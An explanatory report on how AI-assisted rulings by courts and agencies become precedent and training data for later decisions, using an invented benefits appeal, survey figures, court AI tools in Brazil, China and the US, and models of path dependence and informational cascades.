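# AI-assisted rulings as precedent and training data for later decisions

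## How a past decision becomes an input to the next one

An AI-assisted ruling is a decision by a court, tribunal or government agency that an AI model drafted, recommended or informed, regardless of who signed it. Like any other ruling, it joins the corpus, the stored body of past decisions that officials and lawyers search and that developers use to train new models. It can therefore influence later rulings through both the people who read it and the models that learn from it. Lawyers have argued for centuries about how past rulings should influence people's decisions, under the doctrine of precedent, but influence through model training is recent and works differently.

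In an invented case, Joan Marlow receives a disability benefit that stops under the regulations if a claimant misses a medical review "without good cause". She missed hers because her son was ill, and she has no paperwork to prove it. The agency stops her payments, and she appeals. The agency's drafting model produces a ruling against her, on the ground that good cause requires a written record made at the time, such as a doctor's note, and she has none. The draft also includes a passing remark that a sick child would be a weak excuse anyway where another adult lives in the home. An appeals officer reads the draft, corrects a date and signs it. The agency removes Marlow's name and publishes the ruling.

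A month later another officer with a similar file finds the ruling and copies its sentence about written records. The agency's search tool starts listing the ruling near the top of results for "missed review". The following year the developer retrains the drafting model, fitting a new version to newer data. Those data include material that the old version influenced, such as the Marlow ruling. When the next claimant without a doctor's note appeals, the new model drafts a refusal that does not mention Marlow. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which model outputs enter public data, later models train on those data, and errors and biases could compound with each generation.

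### What precedent means

A precedent is a past decision that later decision-makers must, or usually do, follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes two reasons for following one. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which the court made it (able judges, good argument, enough time) give reason to think it correct. It has practical authority if it partly makes the law, so later courts must apply it because of what the earlier court decided. Common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, give precedents practical authority under the doctrine of stare decisis, "standing by things decided". A later court must follow even a decision that was wrong when it was made, unless the later court has the power to overrule it.

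A decision is binding on those who must follow it and persuasive for those who may give it weight but remain free to disagree. Which one applies depends mostly on who made the decision. In *When Precedents Clash*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) outline the civil courts of England and Wales. The Supreme Court's decisions bind every court below it, and the Court of Appeal's decisions bind itself and the courts below it. The decisions of the roughly 170 County Courts bind no court.

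Benefits appeals tend to sit low in such a hierarchy. For example, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), a decision of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals binds only in the specific case it decided. The later text in FindLaw's *Rule 1303. Nonprecedential nature of Board decisions* lets the Board consider earlier decisions that reasonably relate to a new case but requires it to decide each appeal on its own facts. If Marlow's agency has the same rule, her ruling is persuasive at most.

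The binding part of a judgment is its ratio decidendi, the proposition of law on which the result rests. Everything else is obiter dicta, remarks that later courts may ignore. In the Marlow ruling, the requirement of a written record is the ratio, and the comment about another adult in the home is obiter. Real judgments rarely label the two, so later readers have to reconstruct the ratio and decide how general it is. In a well-known case, a manufacturer was liable to a person who fell ill from ginger beer with a decomposing snail in the bottle. The ratio could be a rule about drinks, about anything people consume, or about any article that can injure if its maker is careless. There is also an old dispute over how to identify the ratio. *What About the Precedent* (Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Lord Halsbury located it in the judge's arguments, and the legal scholar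 Arthur Goodhart in the facts together with the outcome.

A later decision-maker who meets an unwelcome precedent has two main options. One is to distinguish it, which means making a narrower ruling based on a difference in the facts. Suppose the next claimant also has no doctor's note, but a flood had closed every clinic in the district. An officer can accept the Marlow ruling and still allow this appeal, because other evidence is enough when nobody could have obtained a record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two formal limits on distinguishing. The new ruling must keep the factors that made up the old ratio, and it must be consistent with the old result, so Marlow, who could have got a note, would still lose.

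The stronger remedy is overruling, which *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) defines for US law as a later court's declaration that a prior decision is no longer binding precedent. Only some courts can overrule a decision, and the change normally applies retroactively as well as to the future. A decision can also lose its force because the court that made it overlooked a binding authority. English lawyers call such a decision per incuriam. In each case, the text of the old decision stays the same, and the change in its status is recorded elsewhere.

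Civil-law systems give past cases a weaker official role, since their courts rely mainly on written codes and statutes. In some of these systems, earlier cases may be cited to a judge, but the judge may justify a ruling only from other legal materials, such as legislation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, many observers nonetheless see an unofficial practice of precedent in these systems, though judges may simply believe that a senior bench with more time is more likely to be right. The European Court of Human Rights also has no formal doctrine of stare decisis, but Valvoda and colleagues cite strong evidence that it behaves as if it had one. The loop can therefore occur outside common-law courts, wherever decision-makers or models take their lead from earlier decisions.

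### Three routes back into decisions

The oldest route is citation. A person finds the Marlow ruling, reads it, judges whether it applies and cites it in a new decision. Lawyers learn to check which court decided it, when, and how later courts treated it. Citation also leaves a record, so anyone who thinks the ruling was wrong can search for the decisions that cite it.

Retrieval adds a search tool before that judgement. The tool compares a query or a half-written draft with the corpus and returns the closest matches, either to a person or directly into the input of a drafting model. *Context-Aware Legal Citation Recommendation using Deep Learning* (2021) describes a tool that suggests citations, drawing on a corpus of more than one million benefits decisions by the Board of Veterans' Appeals from 1999 to 2017. Its developers used the 324,309 decisions that raised a single issue and had complete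 metadata. They gave the model the year of each decision so that it could follow changes in citation habits as new precedents appeared. These decisions do not bind the Board in later appeals, but they influence which authorities the tool suggests.

The third route is training. During training, a language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or part of one), and the training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The program repeats this over billions of words. The Marlow ruling contributes a few thousand of these tiny adjustments, which leave the model slightly more likely to continue "good cause requires" with "a written record". Simpler models that predict only who will win also work from previous cases, as Di Florio and colleagues note, but they output a result and no text.

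Training is the hardest route to inspect. An agency that regrets the Marlow ruling can remove it from the search index in an afternoon and list the decisions that cite it, but it cannot easily tell which of a model's drafts the ruling influenced. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), which describes a large open training corpus, calls tracing a model's predictions back to particular training data an active area of research.

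### Legal authority and statistical weight

A decision's statistical weight in training depends on how much text there is and how often the training program repeats it. This weight may not match the authority a lawyer would give the decision.

The Common Pile, which contains 6.7 million US cases, shows how a developer sets the weights in practice. Kandpal and colleagues assigned weights to whole sources, partly by training a small model on each large source and testing it on general knowledge and common sense. In a training run of a trillion tokens, they used the case law once, so that it made up 1.94% of the mixture, and used documents from the federal rule-making site Regulations.gov six times. The filters they list for case law cover document length, toxic language and personal data. They have no filter for the court's rank, whether the decision was precedential, or whether a later court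 overruled it, so a landmark Supreme Court judgment gets the same weight as an obscure order of the same length.

Most cases create no precedent, because the parties agree on the law and dispute only what happened. US federal appeals courts also mark most of their decisions "unpublished", which refers to their legal status and does not mean they are secret. *Is Unpublished Unequal?* (Brown, Ford and colleagues, 2022) describes these decisions as non-precedential and typically short on reasoning. In the year to September 2025, 85.9% of decisions were unpublished, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-12*. The same courts issued 3,420 precedential opinions that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals*, or about one for every six unpublished decisions.

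Agency rulings add to the imbalance. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) presents a legal training corpus drawn from 35 sources, including court opinions and decisions of the Board of Veterans' Appeals. The corpus has about 23 words from the Board for every 100 words of court opinions in its main US collection, although each Board decision binds only in the case at hand.

Suppose Marlow's agency issues 400 rulings of 1,500 words each that demand a written record, and an appeal court then rejects the requirement in a single 12,000-word judgment. The judgment legally overrides all 400 rulings, but the corpus still contains 600,000 words from rulings that impose the requirement, fifty times the length of the judgment that rejects it.

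That ratio does not determine what a model will do. Later courts quote and discuss leading cases, which gives those cases extra weight in the corpus, and new rulings that apply the appeal court's judgment begin to accumulate once it is issued. A model may also learn from its training text that a higher court's decision prevails, or receive the current law in its input when it drafts. But the text of a decision does not show whether it is still good law, so the model needs another source for that. Lawyers use citators, commercial services such as Shepard's and KeyCite whose editors record whether later courts overruled, criticised or distinguished a case. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) reviews earlier studies which found that these services missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments.

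Models in 2025 were unreliable at identifying how later cases treated earlier decisions. Demir and Canbaz tested four models on passages from 239 later cases, asking how each passage treated an earlier decision. The best result was 79.1%, with only five broad categories to choose from. Zhang and colleagues gave models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that expressly overruled earlier cases and asked which cases were overruled. The best model's answers were completely correct for 73% of the opinions. Newer models are much stronger, so neither figure shows the limit of current models. Both tests were easier than training in one respect, because the relevant passage was in the model's input. In a training corpus, the overruled decision and the judgment that overruled it are separate documents, which a model may process far apart.

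### Entrenched error, frozen norm, value drift

The loop can preserve good decisions as well as bad ones, and consistency is one of the things people want from law. Judging whether something has gone wrong therefore requires a standard for comparison. A useful one is the unassisted standard, meaning the decisions that competent people would reach today without the model.

An entrenched error is a mistake that keeps recurring because the loop no longer produces evidence against it. Suppose the regulations never required a written record, and the model carried the idea over from an unrelated rule about late applications. Once the Marlow ruling has spread, officers stop asking for other proof when a claimant has no note. Some claimants hear that they will lose and do not appeal. The files that would have shown honest people with good reasons but no paperwork are never created, so each new batch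 of decisions appears to confirm the rule.

A frozen norm is a standard that stays fixed in decisions after the reasons or values behind it have changed. Suppose an officer's ruling required a clinic note, which was sensible when every clinic handed one out at every visit. Five years later, most consultations take place by video and nobody issues notes. Competent officers starting afresh would accept a phone record or a neighbour's statement, but the model still drafts refusals for want of a note because nearly all the decisions it learned from did the same. Because the first ruling was right, the problem is harder to spot than a plain mistake.

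Value drift is a gradual shift in what decisions favour that nobody chose. Applying "good cause" requires officers to weigh protecting public money against keeping ill people on a benefit they need. Say officers used to accept a sick child as good cause in most close cases. The first model drafts refusals slightly too often, officers sign most of its drafts, and the next version is trained on rulings that include slightly more refusals. The remark about another adult in the home, which was never binding, appears in more drafts with each version. Several versions later, a sick child hardly ever counts as good cause. A legislature or an appeal court could have made that change openly, but neither did, and an officer who compared each year's rulings only with the previous year's might not notice it.

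## Where AI-assisted rulings already enter the record

Joan Marlow's case is fictional, but courts already do most of what her agency did. Claimants and lawyers file text that a model wrote, judges use models for research and drafting, courts store the resulting rulings, and developers build new tools from stored rulings. The evidence for these steps comes from different countries and varies widely in quality.

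### AI text in filings

In November 2026, Stanford University researchers published estimates of AI use in complaints, the documents that open civil lawsuits, in four US state courts. Their summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, reports that in Santa Clara County, California, the share of complaints examined that showed signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives the same figure for Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection cases. The share rose most steeply among complaints filed by people without lawyers. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that in Santa Clara it went from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026 for this group, compared with about a third for complaints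 filed by attorneys.

AI detectors rely on features of style that are common in model output and rare in human writing. These are harder to find in legal text, because its vocabulary is narrow and lawyers reuse standard passages. One study calibrated detectors for court documents using legal text that had almost certainly come from a model, nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had spotted invented citations, along with a set of control documents. Its method then estimates how many new complaints resemble those filings more than filings from before ChatGPT.

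Depending on its settings, one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints. The reference filings come from people careless enough to submit invented cases, so the method may miss lawyers who edit a model's draft thoroughly. Stanford HAI calls the estimates conservative. Detectors can also wrongly flag human writing. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critique of detection in court filings, cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged the writing of non-native English speakers, and a test in which paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. The Stanford figures are therefore better evidence of a trend across thousands of complaints than of who wrote any particular one.

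Estimates for US federal courts are lower. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports a study that found AI-generated text in one complaint in five. *The New Pro Se* (2026) measured how much sentence length varies, how often words typical of AI appear, and how varied the vocabulary is. It found a net increase of 9.8% in flagged complaints after AI tools arrived, and 13.9% among complaints not written on standard forms. The paper treats its measure as a proxy for AI-like drafting, so the gap between the two studies' results may come from differences in method. *Pro Se Automation*, which covers about 4.6 million federal civil cases, finds that the share filed without a lawyer rose from roughly 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Its count leaves out prisoners' cases.

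All these figures describe what judges read rather than what they write, but a filing can shape a ruling if the judge adopts its argument or wording. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the Stanford study, told Focal News that he worries about unreliable arguments that cite real cases. He also thinks AI could improve complaints from people who otherwise have little access to legal knowledge.

### Judges' use in the United States

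The best figures on US judges' use of AI come from a random-sample survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). In December 2025 they emailed 502 of the 1,738 federal judges in the courts they covered, and 112 replied. They asked how often each judge used twelve products, including ChatGPT and Westlaw's AI research tools, in judicial work. About 62% of respondents had used at least one, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly.

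The researchers also asked judges what they used AI for. Of the 110 who answered, 30.0% chose legal research and 15.5% chose reviewing documents. Two judges (1.8%) used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and three used it to edit them. Five used it to inform decisions, and two used it to make decisions.

Nearly a third of these judges sometimes issue AI-assisted rulings, if using AI for research counts as assistance. A research tool can inform a decision without supplying any of its text, because it influences which cases the judge reads. If only drafting counts, about one in fifty do. That figure rests on two positive answers, so the true share could be three times as high from sampling error alone.

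Other problems with the survey probably make its figures too low. Fifteen judges who ticked "I don't use AI in my work" had already reported using one of the listed products. Law clerks, who help judges with research and drafting, may use AI without the judge's knowledge, and some respondents said they did not know what their staff did. The survey is also a year old. Its largest gap for this report is that only six appeals judges replied, because appeals court decisions bind other courts.

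Smaller reports suggest that judges are increasingly using AI for drafting. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes federal judges exploring AI for jury instructions and procedural histories, the part of an opinion that recounts how the case reached the court. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* covers a National Center for State Courts report in which every participating judge used generative AI, some to draft written work. The center had picked early adopters, so the 100% figure cannot be generalised.

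Pulitzer Center's *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that two large California trial courts, in Los Angeles and Riverside counties, are testing a tool that drafts orders and writes research memos, mostly in civil cases. Litigants do not learn whether the tool was used in their cases. The Los Angeles test began in February 2026 with a product from the company Learned Hand, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*.

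### Brazil's court-built tools

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares the United States with Brazil and China and attributes much of the difference to how each country runs its courts. The United States has 94 federal trial districts and some 15,000 to 17,000 state and municipal courts, with no common policy for buying or using AI. More than 50 courts were reportedly testing AI tools, mostly in separate local projects. Older statistical tools are much more common. All but four states have used pretrial risk assessments, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. These tools inform decisions but produce only a score, with no legal reasoning.

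Brazil's National Council of Justice coordinates technology for nearly the whole judiciary and has a strong reason to automate. About 83.8 million proceedings were active in 2023, and the average judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or 8.6 final rulings per working day. The council built CODEX, a central repository of documents and data from over 337 million proceedings. One of its stated purposes is to train models.

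Several Brazilian courts now have their own generative tools. Judges in Rio de Janeiro's state court can use ASSIS to draft decisions from the case file and existing case law. Developers trained the labour courts' tool, ChatJT, on rulings from every level of those courts, partly so that judges' new rulings would follow prevailing precedents. At the Supreme Court, MARIA drafts summaries and headnotes, which the justices can edit and approve. A headnote is a short statement at the top of an opinion of what the case decided. Many later readers will see it first, so a slightly overbroad headnote could lead them to apply the case too widely, even though the headnote itself decides nothing.

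Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, the country's highest court for non-constitutional matters, handles a high volume of cases, and its decisions guide later ones. When many appeals raise the same legal question, the court can answer it in a single decision that sets a precedent for the rest. A system called Athos groups similar appeals to help staff find such questions, so it affects which ones get a precedent. The court used it for 40% of the new questions it formally recognised in 2020 and 2021. In February 2025 the court announced a second tool, Logos, which helps prepare draft rulings, especially in repetitive cases. Ferrari and colleagues do not report whether judges have used Logos for precedent-setting decisions.

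Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who helped draft the judiciary's AI rules, so the Brazilian part of the comparison draws on direct experience. For the four drafting tools, though, the article mostly cites the courts' own announcements, which describe each tool's purpose but give no count of the rulings it has helped write.

### The Shenzhen courts

The courts of Shenzhen, a Chinese city of more than 17 million people, launched an AI system on 28 June 2024 and had used it in more than 600,000 cases by June 2026. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai describes the system in *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* ("AI Takes Part in More Than 600,000 Shenzhen Cases: How Can Judicial Fairness Be Safeguarded?", 2026). Much of the account comes from Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who interviewed about twenty local judges and developers in 2024.

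The system has three main functions. It summarises the facts from the parties' documents and identifies the points in dispute, suggests questions for the judge to ask at the hearing, and drafts the reasoning section of the judgment. The judge reaches a preliminary decision before the reasoning is drafted. The model then writes reasons that support that decision, and the judge revises them and completes the judgment. The judge remains responsible for the result.

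In this order of work, the judge still decides the outcome, at least formally, but the model writes the first draft of the reasons. This matters for any later model because the reasons take up far more of a judgment's text than the outcome. Liu also worries that a well-argued draft could reinforce a mistake or bias in the judge's first view, since the judge no longer has to test that view by writing out the reasons. Liu presents this as a hypothesis that still lacks sufficient evidence.

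The figure of 600,000 covers cases in which judges used the system, but Yicai does not say in how many of them the model drafted the reasons or how often judges substantially changed its draft. Use is also uneven. Judges who handle small-loan disputes see little point in the drafting function because those cases need hardly any reasoning. Opinions differ on whether it helps in very complex cases. The number of courts using the system is set to grow, as the Supreme People's Court has added it to its national case-handling platform, with a trial in 23 courts before a full rollout.

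### From signed ruling to stored text

A ruling can influence people and models later only if they can access its text. Brazil's central repository gives court developers easy access because it collects documents from many courts' case systems, whether or not anyone cites them.

Chinese courts posted 19.2 million documents on the national public judgments website in 2020, about 5 million in 2023 and nearly 11 million in 2025, according to Yicai. Since January 2024, court staff have also had an internal national database that the public cannot search. Other judges may therefore be able to read an AI-assisted judgment that never reaches the public site, but outside researchers cannot examine it.

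US records are more scattered. Ferrari and colleagues note that full access to federal court records generally requires paying for a commercial subscription or the government's own service, and that state courts have no single point of access. Orders from the Los Angeles trial may therefore reach few outside corpora. Opinions that are accessible face no special barrier for being AI-assisted. The filters listed for the Common Pile's case law, for example, do not screen for AI drafting.

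In a few US opinions, judges openly discuss their use of AI. In a 2024 insurance case, the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT and other models whether installing a ground-level trampoline counts as "landscaping". He described this in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result, and concluded that such models could help judges establish the ordinary meaning of words, alongside dictionaries. In a later case, Newsom asked three models about the phrase "physically restrained", ten times each, and found the answers useful although they varied. In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Ho calls it a mistake to use these models to look up American English, because developers train and tune them to give particular kinds of output. Newsom's concurrences bind no court, but lawyers can cite them, and a model trained on them would learn from the chatbot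 answers they report.

Most AI assistance carries no such label, so text detection is the obvious way to estimate it. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites an informal analysis by Denain that applied text detection to federal opinions from CourtListener, a free online database. Even an accurate estimate of AI-written text would be an imperfect guide to AI influence, because a judge might let a model write the procedural history but do the legal reasoning alone, or might write every word after an AI research tool had left out the most important case.

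### Retrieval or training

The last step is reuse, through retrieval or training. Retrieval can begin as soon as a publisher or court adds a ruling to a searchable database. Jaitley and colleagues found that judges used legal-specific tools more than general chatbots, with Westlaw's AI research products the most common at 38.4%. They note that such tools have access to case databases, which helps reduce invented citations. The same access lets the tools retrieve AI-assisted rulings.

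Training on past rulings is also well documented in some court systems. The Brazilian labour courts' ChatJT was trained on case law, and the Shenzhen developers tuned their model on statutes, legal scholarship and judgments, including those on the national website. In Shenzhen, old judgments may affect new ones mainly through training. Liu explains that Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier cases in their reasons, so the system mainly has to find the right statute, which makes retrieval easier.

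It is still an inference that a later model has learned from rulings an earlier one helped to write. The Shenzhen developers have updated their system several times since its launch, while courts across China kept publishing judgments. If the developers refreshed the training data without excluding AI-assisted judgments, the model has probably already learned from some of its own drafts. Yicai does not report whether they did either. Ferrari and colleagues discuss FaXin, a national Chinese legal model with a database of 320 million entries, and assert that AI-influenced decisions become training data. They cite a forthcoming manuscript for this claim but give no figure for how many such decisions the training data contain.

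The survey shows that the commercial products US judges use have access to case law, but it does not examine their training, so it does not show whether they learn from recent rulings or only retrieve them. If they only retrieve rulings, an AI-assisted ruling can still reach the next judge, but as a named case that the judge can open and check.

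## How precedent makes early decisions hard to undo

A judge who doubts a past ruling may still follow it because the rules of precedent require it, a fresh analysis would take too long, or the judge assumes that earlier judges knew something useful. The law then depends partly on which cases happened to come first, an effect called path dependence. Legal scholars and economists studied path dependence long before courts used AI, so nearly all the evidence concerns ordinary courts or mathematical models of them.

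### Increasing returns, evolution and sequence

In *Path Dependence in the Law*, the usual starting point for lawyers, Hathaway finds three strands of path dependence theory in the common law, drawn from economics, biology and rational choice theory.

The economic strand is increasing returns, in which each decision makes a similar one more likely next time. *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law* (Sourgens, 2016) gives the example of Microsoft Windows, which became hard to displace, even with a better product, once so many people had bought computers that ran it. In law, the return is that a judge who follows precedent does less work and reaches a more precise answer than one who solves the problem from scratch. An officer who wants to refuse an appeal for lack of a written record can copy a sentence from the ruling in the invented case of Joan Marlow. An officer who wants to accept a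 neighbour's word has to explain why, and after fifty refusals has to explain why fifty rulings should not be followed.

Reusing the wording of an earlier ruling saves effort until a statute or a higher court changes the law and that wording no longer supports a ruling. Otherwise, somebody has to decide that a fresh argument is worth the effort. With a drafting model, the usual ruling takes almost no effort to write. The model could also write a careful departure from it in seconds, if an officer thought to ask for one.

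In the strand from biology, law changes by adapting what already exists. Long periods of little change alternate with short bursts, which Hathaway calls punctuations. Conditions outside the courts can change faster than the rules do, so a rule may always lag behind the society it governs, even while judges keep adjusting it. Contract law went through a punctuation in the middle of the twentieth century, when it moved from caveat emptor ("let the buyer beware") to a standard of reasonable fair dealing, partly under the influence of academics.

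A burst is the main chance to correct an old rule. According to Sourgens, one can begin when small changes accumulate until the old standard no longer fits them, or when society has changed so much that the standard becomes untenable. Hathaway worries that bursts are rarer in constitutional law, which may leave it badly out of date. Sourgens replies that the delay gives courts time to absorb new circumstances and lets people plan around stable rules. He also argues that slow legal development does bring marginalised groups under the law's protection over the long run. Much of this disagreement is about whom the delay harms. A predictable rule may benefit a property owner for years while denying a claimant like Marlow this month's payment.

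Sequencing, the strand from rational choice theory, concerns the order in which options come before a court. Suppose an appeals panel of three senior officers can choose among a strict rule (a written record is always required), a middle rule (a written record is required unless the claimant could not get one) and a lenient rule (any credible evidence is enough). Officer A prefers strict, then middle, then lenient. Officer B prefers middle, then lenient, then strict. Officer C prefers the lenient rule but hates vague exceptions, so ranks the strict rule second and the middle rule last.

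In a straight vote between two options, strict beats middle, middle beats lenient and lenient beats strict, each time by two to one. If the panel treats a rejected option as closed, the order of the cases alone decides the outcome:

| The first case asks the panel to choose between | Winner | The next case adds | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict and middle | strict | lenient | lenient |
| lenient and strict | lenient | middle | middle |
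| middle and lenient | middle | strict | strict |

None of the officers changes their mind. The order affects the outcome only because C doesn't rank the rules along a simple scale from lenient to strict. If C did, the middle rule would win in every order.

Undoing an early decision requires the power to reopen a rejected option, and US federal appeals courts restrict that power. *Conflicts of Precedent* (Dickman, 2020) explains that under the "law of the circuit", a panel of three judges must follow the court's past decisions until the Supreme Court or the court's own judges sitting together (en banc) overrule them. The courts disagree about what a panel may do when a later Supreme Court decision undermines an old ruling without clearly overruling it. Some let the panel discard the ruling, while others require an en banc hearing.

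Courts also sometimes leave a precedent standing but stop applying it. The US Supreme Court has never overruled *Bivens*, a 1971 decision that let people sue federal officials for damages over constitutional violations, but it has rejected every such claim it has considered since 1980.

Hathaway concludes that courts should consider relaxing stare decisis where they expect path dependence to be especially harmful. One argument for keeping it strict, even if some errors persist, is that a court has a reason to investigate thoroughly when it knows its ruling will govern many later cases. That argument is weaker for a benefits ruling that a model drafted and an officer checked for a wrong date, because the ruling may spread through later drafts without anyone having investigated much.

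### Rules that other rules rely on

Some old legal rules are much easier to change than others. Bell (2013), in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, attributes this to how far a legal approach is "embedded", meaning how many other parts of the law depend on it. A rule is most deeply embedded when the organisation of the legal system also supports it.

The standard railway gauge has persisted in a similar way since the early nineteenth century, even though none of the equipment that originally fixed it is still in use. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, explains that replacement track has to fit the existing wheels, new wheels have to fit the existing track, and railways almost never replace both at once.

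Marlow's agency could come to depend on its written-record rule in the same way. It could add a box to its appeal form for uploading the doctor's note, teach new officers in its training course to look for one, and set deadlines that allow two weeks to obtain it. A drafting model with the rule in its training data would add to this dependence. The technical lock-in can outlast the legal lock-in, because an appeal court that rejects the rule changes the law in a day, but the agency still has to replace the form, the course, the deadlines and the model.

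### How two rulings can settle a question

Judges may also follow one another without any duty to do so. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how sensible people can end up copying a mistake. An informational cascade occurs when it is best for a person who has seen others' choices to copy them, whatever the person's own information suggests. The first example is a manuscript that two journals have rejected. A referee at a third journal who learns of the rejections will lean towards rejecting it too, even after a favourable reading.

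Suppose a series of judges face the same legal question. It has two possible answers, only one of which is right, and at the start each is equally likely to be the right one. Each judge forms a private view that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Each sees how all the earlier judges ruled but not what they privately thought, and correctly weighs those rulings together with their own view. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the judge follows their own view.

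The first judge has no earlier ruling to consider and rules according to their own view. If the second judge holds the opposite view, it cancels out the first ruling, so they also follow their own view and the rulings are tied. If the second judge agrees with the first, there are two rulings on one side. The third judge then has only their own view to weigh against two rulings, and follows those rulings even if they disagree. The fourth judge knows that the third would have ruled this way whatever their own view, so they learn nothing from the third ruling and also follow the first two. Once one side leads by two rulings, every later judge therefore rules the same way.

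The first two judges are both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, and both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. In the remaining 42% of sequences they split, and the next two judges start again with the same odds. A wrong cascade therefore forms in 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, of sequences. Only about 1% of sequences are still unsettled after ten judges.

The 16% depends on the rule for ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that a person with balanced evidence tosses a coin, which sometimes hides the second judge's view from later judges. With the same 70% accuracy, their formula gives a wrong cascade about 25% of the time.

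Copying still does better than each judge acting alone, since a lone judge errs 30% of the time. But it wastes the knowledge of every judge who rules after the lead is established, so a hundred unanimous rulings in a cascade contain only two judges' worth of evidence more than a tie would. If 25 judges decided separately instead, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

Now suppose the first two judges both adopt the answer of one AI model, which is also right 70% of the time. Their rulings always agree because they come from the same model, but the third judge takes them for two independent opinions, and the cascade starts at once. The cascade is wrong whenever the model is wrong, so the chance of a wrong cascade rises from 16% to 30%. The third judge also overestimates the chance that the two rulings are right, putting it at about 84% when it is 70%.

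This result assumes that the first two judges add nothing of their own and that later judges do not know about the model. If later judges did know, they could count the two rulings as one opinion, and the figure would return to 16%. A model that was right more than about 84% of the time would produce fewer wrong cascades than independent judges with 70% accuracy. The arithmetic shows that agreement between rulings is weaker evidence when they have a hidden common source, but it does not show that AI help makes precedent worse in general.

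### Do courts behave like this?

Because a cascade rests on so little information, a small amount of new public information can overturn it. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why fashions change suddenly. In the example above, a later judge whose own view was right more than about 84% of the time would have good reason to depart from the earlier rulings.

Daughety and Reinganum (1999), in *Stampede to Judgment*, suggest that a wrong line of court decisions may last longer when courts follow one another. In their model, each appeals court has some private information about how a supreme court would interpret the law and also sees what other appeals courts have decided. Later courts rely more on those decisions and less on their own information. The Supreme Court seldom reviews questions on which the lower courts agree, so a mistaken agreement may go uncorrected. Their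 example is a basic provision of a US law that six appeals courts upheld before the Supreme Court struck it down as unconstitutional. The example fits their theory, but the six courts could also have reached the same reading independently.

The legal scholar Eric Talley objected in 1999 that cascades need very restrictive conditions, partly because judges publish their reasons as well as their results. The original model partly supports him, since people who could see their predecessors' private information would eventually change their decisions after a long enough run of contrary evidence. But busy judges may pay more attention to who won than to the doubts in an opinion. Published reasons also help only if they are the ones that persuaded the judge. In Shenzhen, where a model drafts the reasons for a judge's preliminary decision, readers may learn little from a confident text about how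 close the judge thought the case was.

The evidence is mixed on how much US appeals courts follow one another's decisions. *Uncompelling Uniformity* (2024) finds that, on a new question about a statute, some courts ignore other circuits' decisions, some treat them as persuasive, and others treat them as almost binding. Bloomberg Law's commentary *Judges Should Avoid Herd Mentality and a Default to Precedent* criticizes lawyers and judges for often giving weight to a majority of non-binding rulings regardless of the quality of the reasoning. However, the Congressional Research Service lists 97 disagreements between federal appeals courts that arose or deepened in 2025. Courts clearly do not always follow one another, but a list of disagreements cannot show how often they agreed because they were copying.

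### The choice of cases

A court has to state a general rule while looking at a single dispute. *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* (Callander and Clark, 2017) includes this difficulty in its model of how judges learn. The rule can therefore depend on which disputes reach the court. These are not a random sample, because courts rule only on cases that somebody brings and the parties do not settle.

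Suppose 100 claimants appeal after missing a review because of a sick child, and competent officers would allow 50 of the appeals. The agency reads the files first and restores payments in the 30 strongest cases without a ruling. Officers decide the other 70 and allow 20. Anyone who reads the published rulings, or trains a model on them, will see a success rate of 29%, although the officers decided every case correctly.

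The agency may have conceded those cases out of good sense. But an organisation that expects thousands of similar appeals also has more to gain from a favourable rule than a claimant who wants one payment restored. *Litigation, Judicial Path-Dependence, and Legal Change* (Fon, Parisi and Depoorter, 2002) studies unequal stakes of this kind and finds that when judges rely on past decisions, the parties' private choices about litigation can cause a legal rule to consolidate or contract.

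Some litigants choose cases to change the law. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025) models this practice with a high court, a lower court and a litigant. The high court decides cases by a fixed rule. The lower court sees only the high court's past results and learns its own rule from them. In the simplest version, it decides each new case the same way as the most similar past one. The litigant knows how both courts work and picks which cases to bring.

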